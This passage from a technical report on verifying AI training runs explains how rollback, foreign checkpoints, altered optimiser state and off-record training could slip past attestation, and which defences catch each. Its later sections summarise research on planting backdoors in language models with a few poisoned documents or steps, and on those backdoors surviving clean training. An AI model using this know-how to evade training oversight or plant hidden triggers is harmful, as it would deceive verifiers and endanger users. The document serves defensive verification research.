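The training program can't reliably refuse a stale checkpoint on its own, although that would be simpler, because it would have to remember which state it saved last, and its protected memory is lost when the process ends. Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* that storing a hash of the latest state inside the protected region fails for this reason. Everything that survives the restart is on the disk, which the attacker controls.

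A running program can detect swapped data by comparing what it reads with hashes in its memory, but it loses those hashes in a crash. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a rollback during downtime as undetectable for the recovering program. For example, after an honest crash at step 1,600, the program might find a valid checkpoint from step 1,500, and after an attack it would find the same checkpoint with the same signature. Chockler and Gotsman likewise note that a trusted execution environment protects a program only while it is running.

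Chu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a program that allows ten guesses at a password and records the count on disk. An attacker who crashes the machine and restores the old count after each guess can keep guessing indefinitely. Similarly, a trainer who keeps returning to step 2,500 can try unlimited continuations.

### Monotonic counters

The oldest remedy is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can go up but never down, even when the power fails. It works as follows:

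1. When the program saves a checkpoint, it raises the counter by one.
2. It includes the new value in the checkpoint and protects both with a key that only the trusted hardware can use.
3. After a restart, it loads a checkpoint and reads the value inside.
4. It compares this value with the hardware counter and continues only if they are equal.

In the example run, the sixth checkpoint is at step 1,500 and the tenth is at step 2,500. If segment 3 loads the sixth checkpoint while the counter is at 10, the program stops.

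*CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) compares several counters. The last column below applies the counters' limits to a run that saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes.

| Counter | Time per increment | Increments before it wears out | Lifetime at one every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 80–250 ms | 1.05 million | 60 years |
| Trusted Platform Module, a security chip | about 25 ms | 0.3–1.4 million | 17–80 years |
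| Protected area of an eMMC memory card | about 20 ms | 4.3 billion | no practical limit |

Much of the research on rollback tries to avoid the delays these counters cause. Brandenburger and colleagues, for example, emulated an SGX counter with a delay of 60 milliseconds, and their database completed only about 12 operations per second. Such delays hardly matter for a training run, which can easily tolerate a quarter-second pause every half hour.

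Crashes are more of a problem. If the power fails after the program has raised the counter to 11 but before it has finished writing the checkpoint, the newest complete checkpoint has the value 10. A rollback by one checkpoint would produce the same mismatch, so the program refuses to start even though nobody has attacked it. Writing the checkpoint before raising the counter doesn't help. The system that Hartono and colleagues built does this, and a crash before the increment can also leave it unable to start. The program could tolerate a difference of one, but then an attacker could go back one checkpoint at every restart.

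Kirschte and colleagues solve this with a technique from an older system called Memoir. The protected store holds a hash of all the inputs so far, in order, instead of a number. The program adds the new input to this hash before computing. If it crashes, the saved state is one input behind the stored hash, and the program accepts that state only with the same input as before. It also uses the same random seed, so repeating the computation gives the attacker no new result.

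For training, this would mean registering the loaded state, code, data and seed before a segment starts. After a crash, the trainer could only repeat the same segment. Registration would also close a loophole in signing at every save. A trainer who stops a continuation within its first 250 steps produces no attestation, but has seen how the training error develops and can try again with another seed. Kirschte and colleagues found a similar weakness in an earlier system, ElephantDP, which updates its counter only after the computation. An attacker could start a computation, measure its timing, stop the program before it saved anything and repeat this without limit.

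### When the job moves to another machine

A hardware counter belongs to one machine, while a restarted training job often runs on others. If segment 2 starts on a replacement machine, that machine's counter has no connection with the checkpoint. Brandenburger and colleagues consider this the main disadvantage of hardware counters. Somebody trusted has to copy the last value from the old machine to the new one, which is impossible if the old machine is dead. This will often happen in training, since hardware faults cause most unplanned stops. A large checkpoint also comes from dozens of machines, each with its own counter, and the number of machines may change between segments.

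*Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) treats the counters as part of the state that moves with the program. Its system, TALOS, also allows only one running instance per identity, so a move can't leave two copies running. The program has to transfer its state before it moves, which would work for the planned stop at step 2,500 but not for the failure at step 1,130, because a failed machine can't transfer anything.

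### Counters shared by a group of machines

In *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017), several machines store each other's counters. When a program saves its state, it sends the new counter value to protected programs on the other machines. It accepts the new state as saved only after those programs have stored and confirmed the value. After a restart, the program gets its latest value from the group and compares it with the value in the checkpoint. This lets the program recover even if its own machine has lost every counter value.

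The group needs $n = f + 2u + 1$ machines to tolerate $f$ compromised machines and $u$ unreachable ones, so tolerating one of each takes four machines. Matetic and colleagues measured one to two milliseconds per update on a local network. They also found that Intel's own counters disappear when somebody reinstalls the platform software or removes the machine's BIOS battery.

An attacker can defeat ROTE only by resetting every machine in the group to its initial state. This protects well against an intruder in the storage system, but a trainer who owns all the machines can reset them. To protect against a deceiving trainer, someone else, such as the verifier, would have to control enough of the group. This would increase network delay, but the delay would be harmless at one update per checkpoint.

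### Memory kept by the clients

Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), by Brandenburger and colleagues, uses a protected program's clients to detect when the program has restarted from an old state. The program numbers each operation and adds it to a hash chain. Each client keeps the latest number and hash it has received and sends them with its next request. After such a restart, the program's record for that client is older than what the client sends, and the program stops.

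This also resolves the confusion between crashes and rollbacks. A client that gets no reply resends its request, marked as a retry. If the program's record shows that it already finished the operation, it repeats the stored answer. Otherwise, it carries out the request for the first time.

In a training run, the verifier could act as an LCM client, and each save could count as an operation. The verifier would keep one number and one hash, and the program would need both to resume. If segment 3 loaded the state from step 1,500, its record would end four saves before the verifier's. The trainer can't be the only client because LCM assumes that clients follow the protocol.

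When a run has several verifiers, such as the parties to a treaty, the trainer could show each one a different branch. LCM doesn't prevent this, but once two clients have seen different branches, the trainer can't rejoin their histories without one of them noticing, a property called fork-linearizability. Two verifiers can discover the fork sooner by comparing their latest numbers and hashes directly. LCM also reports the number of the latest operation that a majority of clients have seen. If that number stops rising, some clients may be on another branch.

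LCM can move between machines because its state key isn't tied to one processor. The old machine verifies the new one by remote attestation and then sends it the key. If the old machine cannot be recovered, a trusted administrator has to intervene, and in this setting the trainer could not fill that role. With requests handled in batches, LCM reached 72–98% of the throughput of the same database running in protected hardware without rollback protection.

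### Restoring the latest state

Counters and client records detect a rollback, but the run remains stopped until somebody finds the right checkpoint. Chu and colleagues distinguish such detection from rollback resistance, in which the program recovers as if nobody had interfered. Their system, Rollbaccine, copies every disk write to a backup machine. After a restart, the recovering machine gets a list of hashes from the other machine, checks its own disk against the list and replaces whatever is out of date.

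Rollbaccine reduced performance by at most 19% in most application tests. The exception was a simulated mail server that forces data to disk every four operations. Its throughput fell by 71% and its delays grew 2.7-fold. In tests that mainly write data, Rollbaccine was 208 times as fast as Nimble, an earlier system that requires changes to the application. Checking a 600-gigabyte disk during recovery took about 395 seconds. At that speed, a single machine would need about 14 minutes to check a 1.3-terabyte checkpoint like Lablup's. Training writes large files at long intervals, so the slowdown would probably be moderate, but the network would have to carry a second copy of every checkpoint.

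However, an up-to-date disk still contains old checkpoints. Rollbaccine can ensure that the directory is current, with all ten checkpoints and the correct "latest" link, but a trainer can still tell the program to load the sixth. Rollbaccine protects an honest trainer from whoever runs the storage. A verifier who distrusts the trainer needs an independent record of which checkpoint was the latest.

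### Honest rollbacks

Engineers sometimes resume from an earlier checkpoint on purpose, so a rule that rejected every run that did so would also reject legitimate runs. ByteDance, for example, has done it to test new code. Engineers also do it when the training error, or loss, suddenly jumps, and go back to a checkpoint from before the jump. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on training efficiency, describes two cases. The loss spiked roughly 20 times while Google was training PaLM, and each time its engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch of data that had triggered the spike. Meta's engineers lowered the learning rate before restarting OPT.

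*K2-Horizon* (2026), by a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents rollbacks in unusual detail. It distinguishes restarts, which resume from the latest checkpoint, from rollbacks, which resume from an earlier one. The team's largest model, with 375 billion parameters, had 40 rollbacks in 450,000 steps of pre-training, and 35 of them followed a loss spike. The longest went back 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of text. A model with 7 billion parameters had 43 rollbacks, one of which went back 22,124 steps.

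A program started many of these resumes. It checked the loss every 30 minutes for ten consecutive steps above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. If it found them, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before those steps.

In one episode, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. After the run resumed from step 199,500, six attempts reached step 199,538, and in five of them the loss spiked again within a few steps. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared further on. The run then resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, and got further only after a rollback to step 200,000. The team set no limit on repeated resumptions, because repeated failures at one step are a sign that an engineer should look at the checkpoint.

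To a verifier, forty honest attempts from one checkpoint look much like a trainer trying forty continuations and keeping the best. Many of the honest attempts probably failed before the next save, and a system that signs only at saves would have no record of those that did. The attempts from step 199,500 also differed in whether and where they spiked, so a trainer may get different continuations to choose from even without changing anything.

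These rollbacks may not stop the loss spikes. In an experiment in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), rolling back and skipping high-loss batches only delayed them. The paper attributes the spikes to an instability in the weights and optimiser state, which would explain why the K2-Horizon run recovered only after rolling back further. A verifier should therefore expect several rollbacks close together, some of them to much earlier checkpoints.

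### Recording a branch

A verifier can allow rollbacks but require the trainer to record each one as a branch. The first attestation on the new branch would contain the hash of the attestation it continues from and the hash of the last attestation on the abandoned branch. It would also include the reason for the rollback and any change to the code, data, seed or settings. In the example run, $A_3$ would contain the hashes of both $A_2'$ and $A_2$, so the verifier would know the run had reached step 2,500 before it went back. If the trainer skips a batch, as with PaLM, the record has to identify the skipped examples so the verifier can leave them out of the expected data total.

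Keeping these records takes little storage. The K2-Horizon team deletes most old checkpoints, but attestations are short, and a developer can keep them after deleting the checkpoints they describe. At least one developer has also been willing to disclose its abandoned branches. The K2-Horizon team published its training logs, and its count of spikes includes those on abandoned branches, which account for 184 of the 267 spikes in the first phase of the largest model's training.

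The verifier can check some of the reasons given for a rollback. If the training program signs the loss at each step, the verifier can see whether it spiked before the rollback. The declaration can include the rule for automatic rollbacks, and the approved code can then apply it without leaving the trainer a choice. The K2-Horizon thresholds would need occasional amendments because they are fixed loss values that depend on the stage of the run. Manual rollbacks are harder to judge, since the trainer can use a real spike as an excuse to try another seed. The verifier can at least count the branches, add up their steps and compare the total with the machine time.

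### What the chain and the run-level statements detect

A verifier can use a segment chain to detect a stale checkpoint if it has the later attestations. Without them, it needs a record of how far the run went, kept by a counter or party outside the trainer's control.

Among the run-level statements, an endpoint statement can't reveal a rollback. An itemised statement shows the mismatch between steps 2,500 and 1,500 unless the trainer omits the later checkpoints, as with the shortened chain. An observed statement shows the mismatch even then, because it uses the control service's own record.

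| Evidence | Later records available | Trainer withholds later records |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the state was once attested | Not detected | Not detected |
| Segment chain | Detected as a broken link or a fork | Not detected |
| Segment chain with an outside counter or client | Detected | Detected |
| Endpoint statement | Not detected | Not detected |
| Itemised statement | Detected if it lists saved and loaded states | Not detected |
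| Observed statement | Detected | Detected from the service's own record |

The control service can itself be rolled back. If it restarts from an old copy of its records, they may show that segment 2 ended at step 1,500, and the service may sign a false statement even though it is working as designed. Gregor and colleagues built a comparable service, PALÆMON, which holds the expected hash of an application's files and detects a rollback when the files don't match. It runs in protected hardware, and changes to its rules can require approval from several parties, which for a training run could include the verifier. The service's own records would still need a counter or an outside witness that the trainer can't reset.

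## Resuming from another run's checkpoint, or from a partly replaced one

Unlike a stale checkpoint, a foreign checkpoint comes from a different run. The training program will still load it without an error if the two models have the same architecture, because the program only needs blocks of numbers of the expected sizes. Developers often have suitable checkpoints from trial runs or from an earlier version of the model.

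Suppose a developer has a second run whose data include the test questions, which the example run's declaration excludes. Call the second run's states $T_n$ and its attestations $B_1$ and $B_2$. If segment 3 of the example run loads $T_{2500}$ instead of $S_{2500}$, the final model has been trained on the test questions, even though all 1,500 steps of segment 3 used declared data. An intruder could use the same swap to insert a model with a hidden backdoor.

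A verifier who checks the state link rejects this, because $A_2$ contains $h(S_{2500})$ and $A_3$ contains $h(T_{2500})$. Withholding a record helped the trainer with a stale checkpoint, but it doesn't help here, because no segment of the example run saved $T_{2500}$.

Weaker checks miss the foreign checkpoint. Both directories may be named "step-2500". Both states also contain the step number 2,500, so reading it from the loaded state doesn't help here, although it does help against rollback. If the same organisation signed both checkpoints, both signatures are valid, and neither identifies the run its checkpoint came from. Even a monotonic counter can fail if the runs share a key, because each state is the tenth checkpoint of its run and contains the value 10.

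### Why the run identifier has to be signed

The trainer could also swap the attestations and present $B_1$, $B_2$ and $A_3$ as one chain. If $A_3$ contains the hashes of $B_2$ and $T_{2500}$, both links hold and the step ranges add up to 4,000. If the second run used different data, the data commitments would reveal it. But if the two runs differ only in a setting such as the learning rate, their data, code and initial state can all be the same.

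The run identifier reveals this splice, because $B_1$ and $B_2$ contain the hash of a different declaration. The identifier must be a signed field, because if it appears only in a file name or a covering document, the trainer can relabel $B_1$ and $B_2$ without invalidating their signatures.

The state link is still needed when segments have a signed identifier, because the training program takes the identifier from its launch settings. Segment 3 can therefore have the right identifier and still start from a foreign state. If a trainer starts the same declared run twice, both attempts have the same identifier unless the declaration includes something unique to each attempt. Liu and Sharma put a one-time number and a hash of the initial state in the signed first record of a run, and their verifier registers only one attempt for each number.

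### The first segment

Segment 1 has no predecessor, so the verifier has to compare the segment's loaded state with the declaration. This works well when training starts from random weights. If the declaration fixes the seed and the code that generates the weights, the approved program can generate them inside the protected hardware without loading a file.

If a run starts from existing weights, as all fine-tuning does, the declaration can identify those weights by their hash, but the hash doesn't show what training produced them. The final model inherits whatever that training put there, including test questions or a backdoor. Even if every field in the chain that follows is correct, the verifier learns nothing from it about the earlier training.

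Liu and Sharma explicitly make no claim about the initial state, because they want their system to work for fine-tuning. They rely on the verifier having access to the initial weights and optimiser state, and assume that inspection would reveal if a trainer used these to bring in unlimited undeclared information. That seems optimistic for a model with billions of weights. A verifier can check whether the weights match a published model, or ask the model some of the test questions, but nobody can read from the weights everything a model has learned.

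The trainer could also get around the state link by declaring segment 3 as a new run of 1,500 steps with $T_{2500}$ as its initial state, rather than as a continuation. The verifier would then receive a valid chain of one segment. A verifier who wants the model's whole history should therefore reject a chain that starts from trained weights, unless those weights have their own chain or come from a public model the verifier accepts as a starting point.

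### Correct weights with other parts replaced

An attacker can also replace only part of the training state. *LLMTailor* (2026) describes a tool, meant to make checkpointing more efficient, that combines layers and optimiser states from several checkpoints into one that can resume training. Optimiser files normally store their values in long flat lists that are hard to split, so the tool groups the values by layer before training starts. A checkpoint that loads and trains normally can therefore be a mixture of several others, even if every piece of it is genuine.

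Replacing only the optimiser state changes the next step. In training with momentum, the optimiser keeps a decaying sum $m$ of past gradients (the corrections computed at each step). For one weight $w$ and the current gradient $g$, a step might be:

$$m' = 0.9\,m + g, \qquad w' = w - 0.1\,m'$$

Suppose the weight is 2.000 at step 2,500, the saved momentum is 0.5 and the next gradient is 0.1. The next weight update depends on which momentum the program loads.

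| Momentum loaded | Weight loaded | New momentum | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the saved value) | 2.000 | 0.55 | 1.945 |
| 0 (optimiser state missing) | 2.000 | 0.10 | 1.990 |
| −0.5 (from another run) | 2.000 | −0.35 | 2.035 |

A verifier who compares only weights finds 2.000 in every row, yet in the last row the weight goes up instead of down. The difference also grows over later steps, because the old momentum keeps moving the weight while shrinking by a tenth at each step. If all later gradients were the same in both runs, the run that lost its momentum would end up 0.45 away from the honest run.

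A real run diverges just as immediately. *Exact Network Surgery* (2026) compares an uninterrupted run of 500 steps with one that stopped at step 400 and restarted in a new process. With the full state restored, the training errors matched bit for bit. Without the averages kept by AdamW, a common optimiser, the restarted run diverged at step 402, the first step their absence could affect.

Resuming without the original optimiser state may not make the finished model noticeably worse. In *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026), an image classifier that lost its momentum at every gap reached 85.50% accuracy instead of 86.07%, a difference not much larger than the variation between random seeds. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports similar final errors with and without the old optimiser state, after training a 405-million-parameter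 model on 40 billion tokens. At the decay rates used there, 0.9 and 0.95, less than 0.01% of the optimiser's starting averages remains after 200 steps. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) continued training on tasks such as modular addition with reset, original or transplanted averages, and found that even another run's averages had only a secondary effect.

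So a verifier can't rely on a drop in quality to reveal a replaced optimiser state. These experiments also used averages from ordinary training, but an attacker can choose any values, and extreme ones could push the weights a long way before those values fade.

Comparing the model's answers isn't a safe substitute for comparing hashes either, because somebody can rearrange a model's weights so that it gives exactly the same answers but learns differently afterwards. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) tests such an edit on seven models after 5,000 steps. After another 2,500 steps, their average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 23.96, slightly higher than the 23.90 without the edit. Adjusting the optimiser state to fit the edited weights made almost no difference.

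The rest of the training state takes up little space but can matter more. If an attacker moves the data position forward by 500 steps, the model never sees the skipped batches, although the data commitment would show this. A different random state gives the trainer another continuation to choose from. The schedule is perhaps the most worrying part, because many schedules shrink the weight updates almost to zero by the end of a run. If segment 3 started at the end of the schedule, the machines would run 1,500 real steps on the declared data and the weights would barely change. If those data were meant to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, the attestation would list them correctly, but the model would have learned almost nothing from them.

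The state link detects all these changes if both hashes cover the full training state. Chantasantitam and colleagues' fine-tuning attestation for PAL\*M leaves out the optimiser state. Its training configuration could fix the planned schedule, but not the run's position in it. Liu and Sharma hash the optimiser state, in which they include the schedule position, separately from the weights.

Engineers sometimes reset the optimiser on purpose. If each part of the state has its own branch in a Merkle tree, the verifier can accept a declared reset of one branch and still require all the others to match.

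### When the hashed state is not the state in use

The state link also assumes that the program trains the state it hashed. If an attacker swaps the state after the program has hashed it, $A_3$ contains the correct hash of $S_{2500}$ and every check passes, but segment 3 has continued training a different model.

The easiest time to substitute a checkpoint is between hashing the file and reading it again for use, so the program should hash the state it has loaded. *Sentry* (2025) describes a system that does this on the GPU. It moves the model into GPU memory, computes the hashes there and checks them against a signed list, so the check covers the copy the GPU will use.

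An attacker who can run code inside the protected region could still change the state later. A checkpoint file with planted code might provide the way in. Hardware attestation usually measures the software when it starts, so it doesn't reveal such a change. Several members of the PAL\*M team address this problem with a system called EVOLVE, which Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, describe. EVOLVE watches a program while it runs:

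1. Before deployment, a modified compiler changes the program so that nearly every write to memory goes through a monitor. So does every call whose destination the program works out while running.
2. When a request arrives, the monitor authorises one operation, such as running a particular model, and stores the input.
3. During the operation, the monitor checks that only the authorised code writes to the output, and blocks any write to the input or to the monitor's own records.
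4. At the end, the hardware signs the input, the output and four flags. The flags show whether the operation began, whether it finished, and whether any forbidden writes or calls occurred.

The verifier accepts the result only if all four flags are 1. The monitor's policy checks use functions that Chantasantitam and colleagues formally proved correct.

The slowdown depends on how often the program writes to memory, since checking each write takes about half a microsecond. On average, requests took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. In the worst case, they took 3.73 times as long. Networks that do more computation between writes slowed down much less, which is encouraging for larger models.

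EVOLVE is still far from protecting a training run. The prototype only runs finished models on a CPU, and the largest was 29 megabytes. Its monitor can't detect writes by GPUs, which make nearly all the writes in a large training run. Its rules protect the input, the output and the monitor's records, but don't count a write to the model's weights as a violation. To protect a training segment, the rules would have to treat the whole training state as a protected output that only the approved training code could change.

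### What the weights reveal about ancestry

A verifier without a trustworthy hash of the loaded state may still have the weights from steps 2,500 and 4,000, and can test them for signs that they are related. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a test that multiplies the weight matrices within each block of a network, removes a pattern common to all trained networks of this type and compares what remains. The score is close to 1 for closely related models and close to 0 for models that started from different random weights.

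Researchers measured the similarity of ten models to the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Two fine-tuned descendants scored above 0.99, and Code Llama, which was trained much further, scored 0.336. Seven independent models with the same architecture scored at most 0.0004. A checkpoint from an independent run should therefore stand out, but one from a fork of the same run, or from another run that started from the same base model, would look related. The score is also symmetric, so it can't show which of two checkpoints came first.

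*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family to determine which of two checkpoints is the parent of the other. The method treats the difference between two sets of weights as a direction. The directions from a parent to two of its children are usually almost unrelated, while the directions from one child to the parent and to the other child partly coincide. If the two children differ from the parent by equal amounts and at right angles, the cosine of the angle between the directions is 0 at the parent and about 0.71 at either child. The test therefore picks the checkpoint with the lower cosine as the parent.

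The test identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions on a collection of 176 language-model checkpoints. It was less reliable, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, at telling a parent and child from two children of the same parent, which is the harder distinction a verifier would face with a fork. Most of the experiments used published models and their direct descendants, and none covered deliberate tampering.

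Much of this research is about thieves who want to hide where a model came from, whereas a trainer who substitutes a checkpoint wants to fake an ancestry. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider both in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*. In their version of the second case, someone presents a close relative, such as a grandparent, as a model's parent. To test such a claim, the researchers use the weights to construct an artificial model that represents what fine-tuning changed, then check whether the child's knowledge and this model's knowledge together match the parent's. They show that this match must hold if the child descends from the claimed parent, so a failed test counts against the claim, but a passed test doesn't prove it.

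*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact statistical tests of whether one model was trained independently of another, but the tests require training data that developers may not want to disclose. Even convincing evidence of descent wouldn't show that segment 3 loaded exactly the state from step 2,500. Lineage tests are meant to recognise a model after further training, so they would also accept a state that somebody had trained further during the gap.

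### What each record detects

An endpoint statement doesn't reveal this kind of substitution, just as it doesn't reveal a stale checkpoint. An itemised statement can show a mismatch at step 2,500, but a trainer who supplies the hashes can list the correct one twice. The control service behind an observed statement can hash each checkpoint when handing it over, but it can't monitor what happens afterwards in the training program's memory. The table covers a substitution at step 2,500.

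| Evidence | Foreign checkpoint | Correct weights, other parts altered | State swapped after hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching name, step number or signer | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Segment chain that hashes only weights | Detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Segment chain that hashes the full state | Detected | Detected | Not detected |
| Endpoint statement | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
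| Itemised statement with full-state hashes | Detected if the hashes are honest | Detected if the hashes are honest | Not detected |
| Observed statement with full-state hashes | Detected | Detected | Not detected |
| Lineage test on the weights | Likely detected if the runs are unrelated | Not detected | Likely detected if the runs are unrelated |

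## Unrecorded training presented as the resume point

An attacker who has no suitable stale or foreign checkpoint can train one. Suppose segment 2 of the example run has stopped at step 2,500. The attacker copies its last checkpoint to machines that produce no attestations, trains the copy on other data, resets the step number to 2,500 and puts the result where segment 3 will load its starting checkpoint. Call the genuine state $S_{2500}$ and the altered one $S^*$. The altered file has the right name, size and step number. A lineage test on the weights would also accept it, because it was trained from $S_{2500}$.

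A verifier who checks the state link rejects it because $A_2$ contains $h(S_{2500})$ and $A_3$ contains $h(S^*)$. One step of training changes the hash as thoroughly as a thousand steps. As with a foreign checkpoint, withholding attestations doesn't help the trainer. The verifier can't tell what happened from the mismatch alone, but can rule out a stale checkpoint, whose hash would appear in an earlier attestation of the run. If the attestations use Merkle trees, the verifier can also see how much of the state changed. Ordinary training changes nearly every weight and so nearly every branch, whereas a damaged file changes only its own branch.

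A verifier can treat direct editing of the weights the same way as unrecorded training, since in both cases the loaded state is not the saved state. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compares several ways of planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Some use poisoned training data, while a method called BadEdit writes the backdoor straight into the weights. All the models then go through the same rounds of clean fine-tuning. Training and editing differ only in the time and equipment they need, and an edit needs very little of either.

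### Where there is no state link

The example run has three segments and two state links, but there are other points in its history where somebody could alter the model.

Off-record training can occur before segment 1. A run that starts from existing weights inherits whatever off-record training went into them, and a trainer could declare a continued run as a new one. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring large training runs, Shavit (2023) would therefore require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short seed. Fine-tuning can't meet this requirement, so a fine-tuned model still needs a chain of attested segments for its earlier training.

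Unrecorded training can also happen between the last segment and the model's release. The verifier can hash the released weights and compare them with the last saved state, but only if the developer hands over the weights. When users reach the model through a web service, the service may run weights that the verifier has never seen. The chain of attested segments may also cover only the long first stage of training, on general text, which leaves all the later training that turns the raw model into an assistant off the record.

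Conversion is harder to check because it changes the hash even when the developer is honest. Before release, developers often join the parts of a checkpoint into one file, or store each weight with fewer bits so the model runs on cheaper hardware. Because the verifier expects a new hash, it can't tell from the hash whether the developer altered the weights before converting them. To prevent this, the developer can run the conversion in protected hardware and attest it as a segment with zero training steps, with one hash for the input and one for the output. A verifier with access to both files can also repeat the conversion, which takes far less work than training. A simple conversion should give the same file bit for bit. Some methods for storing weights with fewer bits use sample data to decide how to round, so the developer has to declare those data too.

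The last case is a crash that leaves no closing record, as when segment 1 writes its checkpoint at step 1,000 but crashes before signing for it. The trainer might ask the verifier to accept the unsigned file instead of going back to step 750, but that file could contain anything. If the verifier refuses, an honest trainer has to repeat 250 steps, which takes about 21 minutes at five seconds a step. That seems reasonable, given that a run with as many crashes as Llama 3's would give the trainer hundreds of chances to ask for an exception. Alternatively, the verifier could re-run the missing 250 steps itself.

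### How little training it takes

These openings matter more because changing a model's behaviour can take very little training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. Each poisoned document began normally and turned to gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. It failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (word fragments).

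Another experiment by Souly and colleagues closely resembles the attack on segment 3. They took public checkpoints, including the optimiser state, from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000-step training run of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed training from each checkpoint for ten steps, using only poisoned text that switched from English to German after a trigger phrase. After four steps, all three models had learned to switch language at the trigger. The checkpoint's position in the run made no difference, although the earliest had seen only a quarter as much clean data as the latest. In the example run, four steps would take 20 seconds.

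Ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the change. Souly and colleagues trained the latest checkpoint for five poisoned steps and then for the 995 clean steps left in the schedule. On eight standard benchmarks, the resulting model scored within one percentage point of the original.

Switching language and writing gibberish are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dangerous backdoor in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor made them download and run a program of the attacker's choice when they encountered a file path containing a certain company's name, which could turn up in normal work. Hu and colleagues trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and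 then turned them into agents with clean data.

They gave each finished agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the harmful command. By that measure, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the 4-billion-parameter model, 51.9% with the 1.7-billion model and 13.1% with the 0.6-billion model. On a standard set of prompts without the trigger, none of the models produced the command.

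This experiment used 100 million tokens of poison. At Pythia's batch size of about two million tokens per step, the poison would fill about 48 steps, or four minutes of the example run. But Hu and colleagues spread it throughout the first training stage, so their result doesn't establish that four minutes of concentrated training in a gap would work as well.

### Whether later clean training removes it

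Segment 3 trains on declared data for 1,500 steps after the substitution, which might gradually remove the change. In the Pythia experiment, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so most of the decline came early and the backdoor was still partly effective at the end of the run. The clean steps also made the backdoor harder to find. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped.

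Hu and colleagues' backdoor barely weakened when the 4-billion-parameter model went through three clean training stages. Its success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning on example answers, 91.3% after preference training (which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones) and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The form of the poison mattered much more than the clean training. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a note about a software change. Sample conversations in which an assistant followed the rule gave only 3.2%.

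Other experiments had mixed results. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an earlier study that poisoned 0.1% of the data in the first training stage. Three of the study's four attacks survived the later clean stages, but the fourth, meant to make the model answer forbidden requests, mostly did not. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of classifying news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had the backdoor.

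Some clean training does remove backdoors. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that had responded to more than 90% of triggered prompts after poisoned fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues brought the German backdoor close to zero with 250 further steps on German questions that the model had to answer in English. That training taught the opposite of the hidden behaviour, which an honest developer unaware of the backdoor would do only by luck. A verifier therefore can't count on later recorded segments to repair a state that somebody altered in a gap.

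### When clean data strengthens the effect

Adding clean data can even make a poison work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only lists of integers, so the training examples contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. But when they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the instruction, a copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

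Longer training doesn't explain the difference. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced a rate of at most 4%. The clean data had to resemble the poison, since replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers also reduced the rate to zero.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so the model can't tell which of them goes with speaking German, and by default it favours the task. Clean examples show the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their simplified model, the share $L$ of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

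$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the trigger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned examples give $L = 0.03$ on their own. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises it to 0.76.

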